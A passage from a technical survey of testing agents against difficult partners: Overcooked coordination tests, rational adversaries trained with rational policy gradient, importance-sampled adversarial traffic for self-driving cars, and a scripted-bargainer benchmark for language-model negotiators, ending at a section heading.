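Knott and colleagues compared the test scores with a more common measure, the average reward with 20 partners that the agents had not trained with. Ten of these partners were imitation models built from a separate set of recordings, and ten were planners with hand-picked settings. The two measures often disagreed. For example, the fitted planner passed 81 percent of the unusual-state tests and the imitation model passed 21 percent, but their average rewards were 77.7 and 71.8 points, so a developer who looked only at reward would have thought them about equally good.

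Test scores and average reward also supported different conclusions about how to train an agent. Reinforcement learning normally starts every round from the same position, so an agent that finds a good routine has little reason to explore anything else. The researchers instead started rounds from moments in recorded human games. These varied starts raised scores in all three groups of tests, with one exception among the combinations they tried. Average reward, however, stayed about the same for agents that trained with imitation models and fell for those that trained with planners. Results also differed between kitchens, and in the one with pots in the center, varied starts lowered the partner-test scores of agents that trained with a planner.

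Training with 20 partners instead of one gave mixed results. A group of imitation models improved both average reward and test scores, while a group of planners had no effect or made agents worse. Knott and colleagues suggest that the planners differed too much from each other for an agent to learn to work with them all. A mixture of ten imitation models and ten planners produced the highest average reward, but test scores were not much better than with imitation models alone. The higher reward is probably due more to how it was measured than to the training, because the 20 partners used to calculate it were the same kind of mixture. The whole gain also came from one kitchen, which has a corridor that fits only one cook at a time.

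Varied starts raised scores on the partner tests even though they don't change the training partner. This suggests that difficult partners cause trouble partly by putting the agent in situations it has never practiced. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely in 2019, because a planning program that could plan from any position still did much worse with the human stand-in. But that program did badly largely because it planned for a partner that moved perfectly, so its failure doesn't rule out a different cause for the learned agents.

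In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) attribute failures with new partners in the original game mainly to lack of practice, because agents meet only a narrow range of states in training. They conclude that the game is a poor benchmark for coordination with strangers. In their new version, which adds chance events and information that only one cook has, an agent can practice every state and still coordinate badly. The hand-written tests are still useful, since an agent that freezes when its partner leaves has a real fault whatever the cause. But many failures in the original kitchens may call for practice in a wider range of states rather than a better understanding of partners. The original kitchens remain in use, for example in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026).

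### An adversary that only gets in the way

Hand-written tests cover only the difficulties their designers think of. A trained adversary might find others, as one did with KataGo, but not if it turns to self-sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues trained an unrestricted adversary in the smallest of the original kitchens, against an agent that normally scored 240 points a round. The adversary stood in front of the plate dispenser, and the pair scored zero.

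In the payoff table from Lauffer and colleagues, the agent under test chooses a row, the adversary chooses a column, and both receive the number where they meet:

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always plays E, and the agent gets −1 whatever it does.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational. Its policy must be a *best response* to at least one policy that its partner might follow, meaning no other policy would earn the adversary more with that partner. C is a best response to a partner who plays A, and D is a best response to a partner who plays B. E is never a best response, because C and D always earn at least 0. The adversary can still cause trouble, because it does not have to respond well to the agent it is actually facing.

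Suppose the agent always plays A. The rational adversary plays D, as if it expected B, and the agent scores 0. From this score, unlike the −1, the agent can learn that it would do better by sometimes playing B. If it plays A with probability *p*, it scores an average of *p* against C and 1 − *p* against D. The lower of these is highest when *p* = ½, where the agent averages 0.5 against every rational partner.

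An agent that mixes equally has this guarantee, but it never averages more than 0.5, while one that always plays A scores 1 with partners who play C. If most partners play C, always playing A is better. The players choose only once here, so the agent can't watch its partner and adapt as the better of the two corridor robots did.

### Training an adversary to be rational

It is hard to check whether a neural network's policy is a best response to something. Lauffer and colleagues' training method, *rational policy gradient*, avoids this check by controlling what the adversary learns from. The adversary learns mainly by trying to score well with a third agent, the *manipulator*, and is never rewarded for making the agent under test do badly. The manipulator chooses its behavior so that the adversary picks up habits that clash with the agent under test. The researchers call agents that learn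 only to score well *base agents*.

In the payoff table, if the agent under test always plays A, the manipulator can play B. The adversary then learns to play D because that earns 1 with the manipulator. The adversary still plays D when it meets the agent under test, and both score 0. The manipulator can't teach the adversary to play E because E scores badly with both A and B.

With a fixed agent under test, one round of training works as follows:

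1. Make a temporary copy of the adversary.
2. Have the copy play with the manipulator, and adjust the copy to raise their joint score. Repeat this for a set number of look-ahead steps.
3. Have the adjusted copy play with the agent under test, and record the score.
4. Work out how a small change in the manipulator's behavior would have changed what the copy learned, and so the score in step 3. Change the manipulator in the direction that lowers this score.
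5. Discard the copy, and let the real adversary take one ordinary learning step toward a higher score with the manipulator.

After training, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

Step 4 is the unusual one. Let θ stand for the adversary's parameters, φ for the manipulator's and *a* for the agent under test, and let α and β be small step sizes. With one look-ahead step, the updates are:

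θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ U(φ, θ)

φ ← φ − β ∇_φ U(a, θ′)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the score fastest. The manipulator doesn't take part in the game scored by U(a, θ′), so φ affects that score only through what the adversary learned. The second update therefore has to differentiate through the first, which takes extra computation. Estimates from sampled games are also noisy, so the method needs large batches.

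The adversary also plays a small share of its training games with the agent under test, and tries to score well in those too. Without these games, it might do badly with that agent only because it had never played with a similar one. If the share is too large, the adversary learns to cooperate and the manipulator loses its influence.

### What rational adversaries found

In the kitchen where the unrestricted adversary blocked the plate dispenser, the rational adversary learned to walk counterclockwise. The agent under test had learned in self-play that both cooks walk clockwise. Each waited for the other to move, and the average score fell from 240 to 4.6, or from twelve soups a round to about one every four rounds. Walking counterclockwise works well with a partner who does the same. People in the 2019 study did something similar, going around the ring-shaped kitchen in the direction the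 agents didn't expect.

In an earlier draft, Lauffer and colleagues reported that the search found a weakness in only two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1.

They made a more systematic comparison in a game in which two agents walk around a grid collecting red and green coins. When the agents interact, the game picks a coin from those they have collected, and both score 1 if the colors match. In the version used for these tests, the agents can't see each other's position. The researchers trained agents in several ways, froze them and tried three kinds of adversary:

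- an unrestricted adversary that minimizes the score;
- a rational adversary that minimizes the score;
- a rational adversary that maximizes *regret*, which is U(b, c) − U(a, c), where *b* is another agent that learns to work with the adversary *c*.

The regret adversary looks for behavior that some other agent, *b*, can handle but the agent under test, *a*, can't. It still has to be rational, because otherwise it could cooperate with *b* and sabotage *a*.

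| How the agent under test trained | Score in training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational adversary, lowest score | Rational adversary, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| In a pair trained to play differently | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a score-minimizing rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a regret-maximizing rational adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

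The unrestricted adversary gave every agent the same score. The score-minimizing rational adversary barely lowered the self-play agent's score, but the regret adversary cut it to 0.16. If both adversaries really are rational, the score-minimizing one could have used the regret adversary's strategy to lower the score much further, but failed to find it. A good score against a single rational adversary is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even though requiring rationality prevents self-sabotage.

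Training against the regret adversary gave the best protection, with little loss in ordinary play. However, both adversaries had the same goals in training as in the tests, so these agents had already practiced with that kind of partner.

Lauffer and colleagues also used the method to train pairs of agents that each score well with their own copies and badly with the other. In the smallest kitchen, pairs trained without the rationality condition scored 240 with their own copies and only 1.25 with each other, because they blocked the plate dispenser. Pairs trained with the condition scored 240 in both cases. The researchers conclude that this kitchen allows very little real variety in cooking styles, and that agents do badly together there only if they have a reason to sabotage. The counterclockwise walker, from the same kitchen, is a counterexample. The agents trained with the condition more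 likely scored well together because they had learned to adapt to each other, which a self-play agent never has to do.

In larger kitchens, agents from separate runs of this training also worked together much better than self-play agents from separate runs. The advantage was less consistent in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. In simplified versions with three and four colors, self-play agents trained with more randomness already cooperated well with each other.

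The rationality condition makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum game, because the policy that pushes the agent under test to its lowest score is also the adversary's best response to that agent. A rational adversary can also be harsh when the players' interests only partly conflict. In the game of chicken, for example, never swerving is a good response to a driver who always swerves. Lauffer and colleagues found that adversaries learned not to swerve both with and without the rationality condition.

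### Whom the condition lets in and keeps out

Read literally, the condition allows more policies than its designers intended. If a cook stands at the only serving counter for the whole round, every policy scores zero with that cook, so every policy is a best response to it, including blocking the plate dispenser. The payoff table includes no such partner, but many kitchens allow one. The training method is stricter than the definition in this case, because an adversary that always scores zero with its manipulator has no reason to learn to block. It might stay as clumsy as it was at the start of training, though, which would also lower the score of the agent under test.

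Another gap is that a best response has to be good only in the situations that the two partners actually reach. An adversary could respond perfectly to a manipulator that always starts by stepping left, cooperating with it throughout, and still sabotage every partner that starts by stepping right. The practice games with the agent under test make this less likely, but Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to produce truly rational policies.

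The condition also excludes many partners that an agent will meet. When Knott and colleagues fitted their planner to recordings of people, the estimated chance of pausing at each step averaged 0.6 across kitchens. A cook who pauses that often isn't playing a best response to a competent partner. Read strictly, the condition would therefore exclude ordinary human play, along with people who are tired, careless or confused. The hand-written tests include two of the clearest examples of excluded partners, one who stops moving and one who moves at random.

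Other partners look irrational only because the score doesn't account for their preferences or limits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent that had trained with a population of partners ignored this preference and spoiled the tomato soups by adding onions. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses partners who can't do certain jobs, such as handling plates or delivering dishes, but plan well within their limits.

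| Partner | Is this a best response to a competent cook? |
|---|---|
| Walks counterclockwise | Yes, to one who does the same |
| Insists on delivering the soup in its hands | Yes, to one who steps aside |
| Fetches only tomatoes | Only if the score includes its dislike of onions |
| Can't handle plates | Only compared with other things it is able to do |
| Stops moving | Usually not |
| Moves at random | No |
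| Blocks the serving counter | No |

A tester can have an otherwise sensible partner make random mistakes at a chosen rate. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) measures how much of its original score an agent keeps in Overcooked as this rate rises. Agents trained to be cautious about bad outcomes kept more of their score than agents trained by a standard method, and also did better with partners they had never met. Training that allowed for imperfect choices but did not encourage caution gave no such advantage with new partners.

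The last three partners in the table are all irrational, but they differ in how useful they are in a test. A partner who stops moving in a corner leaves the agent free to make soup alone, so a low score shows a fault in the agent. If the same partner stops at the serving counter, no agent can score. In Forced Coordination, one of the original five kitchens, neither cook can serve a dish without the other's help, so every agent scores zero if its partner stops moving, wherever the partner stands.

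## Simulated traffic that tests self-driving cars

Real traffic rarely exposes serious faults in a self-driving car, so researchers simulate traffic in which other vehicles create dangerous situations more often. Some researchers want to estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic, which is an average over the ways other vehicles behave. Others look for the car's worst performance when other vehicles behave in ways they reasonably could, which is a minimum over those behaviors, and they have to decide what counts as reasonable.

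### Waiting for 30 crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) simulated a self-driving car on a two-lane highway, among vehicles that drove as people ordinarily do. The car crashed in about 1.58 of every 10 million tests, each covering 400 meters.

Suppose a tester runs *n* episodes, each with a probability *p* of a crash, and uses the share that end in a crash as the estimate of *p*. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 90 percent confidence interval extends z = 1.645 standard errors to each side. Dividing that distance by *p* gives the relative half-width *h*, which is the margin of error as a fraction of the crash rate:

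h = z √((1 − p)/(pn))

Solving for *n* gives the number of episodes the tester needs:

n = z²(1 − p)/(p h²)

With p = 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ and a half-width of 30 percent, the test needs 2.706/(1.58 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.09), or about 190 million episodes, which add up to 76 million kilometers of driving. When *p* is tiny, the formula reduces to np ≈ z²/h² ≈ 30, so the tester must observe about 30 crashes, however rare they are, and must do so again after a software update.

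### Making dangerous moves more common

Most episodes tell the tester nothing because no other vehicle does anything dangerous. Feng and colleagues make dangerous moves more common and then correct for having done so:

1. **Model ordinary traffic.** Using recordings from two large driving studies in Michigan, they built a model that gives the probability of each maneuver a vehicle could make in its current situation. Every tenth of a second, a vehicle chooses one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking, or changes lane to the left or right.
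2. **Find the critical moments.** A formula approximates the chance of a crash within about the next second. It picks out the moments when another vehicle's choice could matter, the vehicle that poses the greatest threat, and the maneuver that makes it a threat.
3. **Change the odds of that maneuver.** A neural network sets the probability, ε, that this vehicle makes the threatening maneuver. The vehicle's other maneuvers share the remaining 1 − ε in their ordinary proportions. All other vehicles drive normally, as this one does at uncritical moments.
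4. **Record how unusual the episode was.** The software calculates an *importance weight*, which is how likely the episode is in ordinary traffic divided by how likely it is in the test.
5. **Average the weighted crashes.** A crash that ordinary traffic would almost never produce counts for very little.

The result is traffic that looks normal for most of an episode, until one vehicle cuts in or brakes at a bad moment.

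### Recovering the ordinary crash rate

Let *x* stand for everything the traffic does in an episode, P(x) for the probability of *x* in ordinary traffic, and q(x) for its probability in the test. Let I(x) be 1 if the test car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the ordinary crash rate unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · I(x)

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) · P(x)/q(x) over test episodes. With W(x) = P(x)/q(x) as the importance weight, the tester can therefore run *n* test episodes and calculate:

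estimate of p = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) W(xᵢ)

The weight is a product over the time steps of the episode. If s_k is the situation at step *k* and u_k is what the other vehicles do, then:

W(x) = Π_k P(u_k | s_k)/q(u_k | s_k)

The factor is 1 wherever the tester left the traffic unchanged. The test car's choices don't appear because the car follows the same policy in both kinds of traffic, so the tester doesn't need to know how the car works.

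Suppose a neighboring vehicle cuts in front of the test car in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary episodes. The car crashes in a tenth of these and never otherwise, so its ordinary crash rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester makes the neighbor cut in half the time, so each cut-in episode gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Of 1,000 test episodes, about 500 include a cut-in and 50 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the ordinary rate. Getting a confidence interval with a half-width of 30 percent of the crash rate would take about 3 million ordinary episodes but only about 570 test episodes.

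The weights make the estimate correct on average, but the estimate from a single test can still be far off. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 100,000 episodes without a cut-in, which doubles its true crash rate to 2 in 100,000. Only 500 of the 1,000 test episodes have no cut-in, so 199 out of 200 such tests will include no crash of this kind and will give an estimate of about half the true rate. The other test will include one such crash, with a weight of about 2, and will give an estimate roughly 100 times too high. The tester therefore has to choose the changes to traffic carefully, and Feng and colleagues train the neural network to do this.

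### Training on critical moments only

The network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favors precise estimates:

r(x) = −I(x) · W_π(x) · W_b(x)

Here W_π is the episode's weight under the network's current settings, and W_b is its weight under the policy that collected the training data. An episode without a crash gets a reward of 0. A crash has a large weight if ordinary traffic produces it much more often than the test does, and a crash with a large weight gets a large penalty. The network can reduce this penalty by making such crashes more common in the test. Maximizing the average reward is the same as minimizing the variance of the estimated crash rate.

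Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues addressed this with *dense deep reinforcement learning*, which discards the moments when nothing the other vehicles could do would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins the remaining moments as if they were consecutive. On the two-lane highway, this removed 95.7 percent of episodes entirely and 99.78 percent of all time steps. On a simpler task, in which the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, the dense version learned to cause them, while ordinary training made no progress.

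The same policy collects the training data throughout, with ε set to 0.01. When the researchers instead collected data with the network's current policy, the finished test underestimated the crash rate. The network was not penalized for crashes that never appeared in the data, so it could earn more reward by keeping hard-to-estimate crashes out of the test.

### From 190 million episodes to 91,000

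With the trained traffic, Feng and colleagues needed an average of 91,000 episodes to reach a 30 percent half-width, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic, or about 2,100 times as many. The car crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 test episodes, roughly 20,000 times its ordinary rate, and the weighted results agreed with those from ordinary simulation. The same traffic also worked on a second driving system without further training, cutting the number of episodes by a factor of about 1,000. The number fell from 1.7 million to 1,800 for 25-kilometer trips and from 8.9 million to 3,760 at a simulated German roundabout.

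Feng and colleagues also report that the test reproduces how often each type of crash happens and how severe crashes are. The evidence for this is weaker, because they compared the test with 234 million ordinary episodes, which would contain only about 37 crashes at the measured crash rate. That is enough to check the overall rate but not the rate of each type.

They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the car by radio. The confidence interval for the estimated crash rate narrowed to plus or minus 30 percent of the estimate after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. With ordinary traffic, the same precision would have required about 25 million and 21 million tests.

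These trials show that the method works with a physical car, but their crash rates don't apply to real roads. The full traffic model would still have required around 10,000 laps, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler one. The car also received other vehicles' positions by radio, so the trials tested its decisions but not its ability to detect those vehicles.

### What "unbiased" assumes

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected result is the same as in their simulation of ordinary traffic. This requires the test to give a nonzero probability to every episode in which ordinary traffic could cause a crash. If q(x) is zero for such an episode, it never happens in the test, and weighting the results cannot correct for its absence.

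The estimate's accuracy for real roads depends on the driving data. In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in once in 1,000 episodes but the model's rate is once in 10,000, the estimate will be ten times too low. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. This is a serious problem because the maneuvers that matter most are rare, so the recordings contain few examples of them. People may also drive differently around a self-driving car than they did around the human drivers in the recordings. The tests also vary only vehicle movements and road layout, not other conditions such as weather.

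Some events lie outside the model. On December 11, 2023, a Waymo self-driving car in Phoenix hit a pickup that another vehicle was towing backwards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a filing with the US road safety regulator. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) adds that the pickup was at an angle to the towing vehicle, which was improperly driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane. The collision was one of two minor ones in quick succession. NHTSA's recall notice (2024) describes the fault as software that could inaccurately predict a towed vehicle's movement. Waymo had updated all 444 affected vehicles by January 12, 2024.

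Simulated vehicles in the traffic model of Feng and colleagues can only accelerate, brake and change lanes. They always travel in the direction they face, so the model would never have produced a pickup being towed backwards, however many episodes it ran.

### Attacks that the test car could have avoided

Determined drivers can ram any car, however well it drives. Such crashes do little to distort a weighted estimate, because ordinary traffic almost never behaves that way and the crashes get tiny weights. They matter much more in a search for the worst case. When Feng and colleagues trained traffic simply to cause crashes, one of the resulting crashes involved three vehicles surrounding and trapping the car, which is little evidence of how well the car drives.

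The rationality condition from the cooking game addresses a similar problem, but traffic researchers have mostly used other limits. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained one attacking car on a simulated three-lane highway and rewarded it only for crashes that were the test car's fault. The attacker earned 1 point if the test car made no attempt to avoid the crash and 0.5 if the test car braked hard or abandoned its lane change. The attacker lost points if another car was at fault. The researchers took their rules for assigning fault from the formal model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. In a rear-end collision, for example, the car behind is at fault.

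With ten cars on the road, crashes that were the test car's fault and that it made no attempt to avoid rose from none to 821 per million episodes. The test car's training had treated all crashes as equally bad. In one episode, it had to choose between hitting the car in front and being hit by the car behind, and it hit the car in front. Under the rules, the test car was at fault, but it may not have been able to avoid both crashes.

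Blame also depends on the law. In 504 of the 1,172 crashes where the test car was at fault, two cars moved into the middle lane from opposite sides, which made this the most common type. Zhang and colleagues followed Chinese traffic law and held the car from the left mainly responsible, although they say both drivers share the blame.

The attacker also caused 657 crashes in which another car was at fault despite trying to avoid the collision. The rewards may explain why, since the attacker lost 0.5 points for such a crash but 1 point for letting the test car get away.

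Another approach is to require attacks to look like real driving. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, run each scene twice. In the first run, the other vehicles follow a recording while the system under test drives. A prediction model trained on real traffic then proposes 32 paths for one of the other vehicles, and the researchers score each path τ by multiplying three factors:

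score(τ) = p · c^(w_c) · e^(−w_j J)

Here *p* is the probability the prediction model assigns to the path, *c* is larger the sooner the path would hit the test car, and *J* measures sudden changes in acceleration. The weights w_c and w_j set how much collisions and smoothness matter. The vehicle follows the highest-scoring path in the second run. Because the factors are multiplied, a path that real drivers would almost never take scores close to zero even if it leads to a crash. But the score doesn't account for who is at fault, and by favoring early collisions it tends to give the test car less time to react.

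In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) try to give the test car time to respond to danger. They start from a model that generates realistic traffic and steer one vehicle toward a dangerous maneuver. At intersections, the vehicle aims for where the test car is going to be, because aiming for its current position often produced abrupt crashes that the car could not avoid. On highways, the vehicle cuts in and slows down at a preset rate.

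Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, limit the number of attackers as well as how they move. They begin with a *world model*, here a neural network that predicts how traffic will develop, and train it to make selected vehicles drive adversarially. At most two vehicles in a scene can attack, and they use the same set of basic motions as ordinary vehicles. To measure an attacker's effect, they rerun the scene with that vehicle driving normally and compare the test car's scores. A second attacker joins only if the system predicts it will make the scene harder.

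The table compares results from these four methods. UniAD is a neural network that turns camera images into driving decisions. A *planner* is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path.

| Source | Limit on attacks | What it measures | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Test car must be at fault | At-fault crashes per million episodes, ten cars | 51 | 1,172 |
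| Geng and colleagues | Plausible, smooth path | Scenes that UniAD completes | 86.7% | 39.8% |
| Pal and colleagues | Realistic traffic, gradual braking | At-fault collisions, two planners | 4% and 4% | 23% and 26% |
| Nie and colleagues | At most two attackers, ordinary motions | Average score of seven planners | 70.24 | 67.46 |

The results don't show which attack is strongest, because the systems, scenes and measures all differ. Small drops in score can still be informative. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, all seven planners scored lower under attack, but the collision part of the score barely changed, averaging 87.7 without the attack and 87.4 with it. Scores fell mainly because the planners made less progress and had more close calls. More aggressive attacks disrupted traffic more but looked less like real driving.

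Pal and colleagues found that the planner that scored higher in ordinary traffic scored lower under attack. Its score fell from 84.65 to 53.96, while the other planner's fell from 80.49 to 67.29. Neither planner tried to steer around the danger. The researchers tested only 25 scenes, which they selected by hand, so the reversal may not hold more widely. The difference between 23 and 26 percent in the table is less than one scene.

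Some methods reject unfair attacks instead of giving them a low score. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) discards any attack that breaks traffic rules or the laws of physics, or in which more than one vehicle hits the test car. Up to two other vehicles can crowd the car but can't touch it. The method produced collisions within the traffic rules and physical limits in 92.4 percent of scenes, but the test car was repeating its recorded path and couldn't brake or swerve. When the car could respond, using its responses to revise the attack raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

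None of these limits guarantees that a better driver would have avoided the crash. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), a review of testing methods, describes a method called CCTest that directly calculates whether a crash is avoidable. It uses braking distances and acceleration limits to construct the hardest situations that a car could still handle. For example, a car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 8 meters per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop. If a vehicle blocks the road 20 meters ahead, braking alone can't prevent a crash. If the vehicle is slightly more than 25 meters ahead, the car will stop in time only if it brakes immediately.

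### Recorded, rule-based and learned traffic

Even when only one or two vehicles attack, the simulator must also control the rest of the traffic. The simplest method is log replay, in which each of the remaining vehicles repeats its recorded path. Replay causes collisions that real drivers would have avoided, and it can also hide the test car's mistakes. If the original driver waited at a merge and the test car pushes in, the replay can't show whether the other drivers would have made room, braked sharply or swerved into another lane.

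Many simulators instead use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's speed based on its distance from the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. IDM cars brake for a test car in front of them, but they stay in their lanes and largely ignore vehicles to the side.

The choice between replayed traffic and IDM traffic can change which planner scores higher. Nie and colleagues list scores for a set of difficult scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving that scores planners from 0 to 100 on safety, progress and comfort. With replayed traffic, a learned planner called PLUTO scored 70.03 and a rule-based one called PDM-Closed scored 65.08. With IDM traffic, PLUTO fell to 59.74 and PDM-Closed rose to 75.19.

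In nuPlan-R, Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM cars with cars controlled by a model that learned from recorded driving. The cars that interact most with the test car respond to it, while the rest follow their recordings. The model's cars change lanes, cut in and sometimes move aside slightly to let the test car through. By several measures, they move more like real traffic than IDM cars do, although they leave the road more often.

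Peng and colleagues tested eight planners in both kinds of traffic. In randomly chosen scenes, the scores changed but the order of the planners stayed exactly the same. In the difficult scenes, the order changed considerably:

| Planner | Type | Score with IDM traffic | Score with learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 76.07 (1st) | 67.44 (3rd) |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 (2nd) | 67.33 (4th) |
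| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.83 (3rd) | 75.70 (1st) |
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 (4th) | 57.49 (5th) |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.34 (5th) | 73.41 (2nd) |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.44 (6th) | 51.12 (7th) |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.06 (7th) | 55.71 (6th) |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.80 (8th) | 46.13 (8th) |

Every planner that uses rules scored lower in learned traffic, and four of the five learned planners scored higher. Peng and colleagues conclude that the old benchmark favored rule-based planners. This is plausible because PDM-Closed builds on IDM and simulates possible paths before choosing one, so it should do well when the traffic also follows IDM. But the new benchmark could favor learned planners for a similar reason, since both they and the learned traffic imitate recorded human driving. The results show that the ranking depends on the traffic, but they don't show which ranking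 would hold on real roads.

A better argument for the learned traffic comes from having the test car repeat the human driver's recorded path. In the randomly chosen scenes, this path scored 94.03 with replayed traffic and 94.25 with learned traffic, but only 75.86 with IDM traffic. The path worked well on the road, so its low score with IDM traffic indicates a problem with that traffic. The check is only partly independent, though, because many vehicles in the learned traffic still follow their recordings.

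A recorded human path is also good only in the situation the driver faced. Nie and colleagues report that the recorded path scores just 14.76 on InterPlan, a benchmark of unusual situations that require a lot of interaction.

### What one carmaker uses

Song and colleagues asked 21 practitioners at a large carmaker which published testing methods would be useful to them. The company already uses techniques like *subset simulation*, another way to estimate the probability of rare crashes. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a tenth of episodes bring another vehicle fairly close, a tenth of those bring it closer still, and so on for six steps ending in a crash, the crash rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each step, the method makes small random changes to the most dangerous episodes so far to find worse ones. The practitioners said such methods struggle when many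 details of a scene can vary.

Many of the company's test scenes are still recordings that engineers can't freely change. The practitioners said they were moving from fixed scenes to traffic that reacts to the car. They found CCTest highly valuable because differences between systems are clearest near the limit of what a car can handle. They were skeptical of methods that reward traffic just for making the test car break a rule, such as a speed limit, because the resulting scenes can be unrealistic and hard to interpret.

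The practitioners worried about the complexity of the method by Geng and colleagues, but they liked that it could generate realistic camera images and wanted something similar for other sensors, such as lidar. They gave lower priority to finding deadlocks, in which several self-driving cars each wait for another to move, but said deadlocks could matter more where many such cars share the road.

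## Language-model negotiators facing scripted bargainers

Researchers have often tested language-model negotiators by letting two models bargain with each other and comparing the prices they agreed on. These tests lack a control that driving simulations offer. When a simulated vehicle cuts in and the test car crashes, the tester can rerun the scene with that vehicle driving normally. A newer approach to testing negotiators replaces one of the models with a program that uses known formulas to make every pricing decision.

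### Why two models can't show who bargained badly

Suppose a seller will accept any price above $400 and a buyer will pay up to $600. Economists call these limits *reservation prices* and the $200 between them the *surplus*. If the two settle on $450, the seller gets only a quarter of the surplus. We can't tell from the price alone whether the seller gave in too easily or the buyer bargained unusually well.

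A model can profit from its own mistakes. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 divided a sum of money with the weaker GPT-3.5. In one game, GPT-4 proposed a fair split, and GPT-3.5 replied with a trade that was impossible under the rules. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but ended up offering GPT-3.5 most of the money. Judged by payoffs alone, GPT-3.5 would look like the better negotiator.

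Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen result could mean that these models buy well, sell badly or both. In matches between companies' best models, Qwen kept only 27 percent as a seller, which suggests that weak selling is at least part of the explanation. But swapping the buyer and seller roles between two companies' models changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points, so a model's share depends heavily on its opponent.

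One remedy is to average over many opponents. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five leading models play each other in both roles across 15,000 negotiations. The results show which models do well against the other four, but not how much a perfect bargainer would have earned, and the ranking could change if a sixth model joined.

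### A bargainer made of formulas

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a benchmark called TERMS-Bench, in which a language model bargains over a single price with a scripted counterpart. At the start of each negotiation, the simulator gives the counterpart a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The model sees only the counterpart's prices and messages. A scripted seller works as follows, and a scripted buyer mirrors it:

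1. **Opening.** The seller's first price is above its reservation price by a partly random amount, which is smaller if the seller is urgent or conciliatory.
2. **Accepting.** The seller never accepts less than its reservation price. It accepts a higher offer with a probability that depends on the price, its urgency, the time left and the buyer's recent behavior.
3. **Conceding.** If it refuses, it lowers its price by some fraction of the distance to its reservation price.
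4. **Walking away.** From the halfway point on, it may leave if the buyer's current offer is below its reservation price. A larger shortfall makes this more likely.
5. **Talking.** Once the program has fixed its decision and price, it picks a tone and a posture, such as friendly and ready to compromise. GPT-5.2 then writes a message to match.

The message can't change the price, because the program has already chosen it. The tester can therefore change how the seller talks without changing how it bargains.

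The chance that the seller accepts an offer above its reservation price is:

P(accept) = σ(6x + u − 2(1 − √(k/K)) + h)

Here *x* is how far the offer exceeds the reservation price, as a fraction of the range of allowed prices. The seller's urgency is *u*, the current round is *k* and the last round is *K*. The term *h* adjusts for how the buyer has been conceding. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

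If the seller refuses and stays, the fraction of the remaining distance that it concedes is:

λ = 0.12 + 0.28u − wm + s

Here *m* is the buyer's average recent concession as a fraction of the price range, and *w* sets how much the seller exploits these concessions by holding firmer. The stance term *s* is 0.1 for a conciliatory seller, 0 for a neutral one and −0.1 for an aggressive one. The program also adds a little random noise to each price, but the seller never raises its price.

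### One negotiation in numbers

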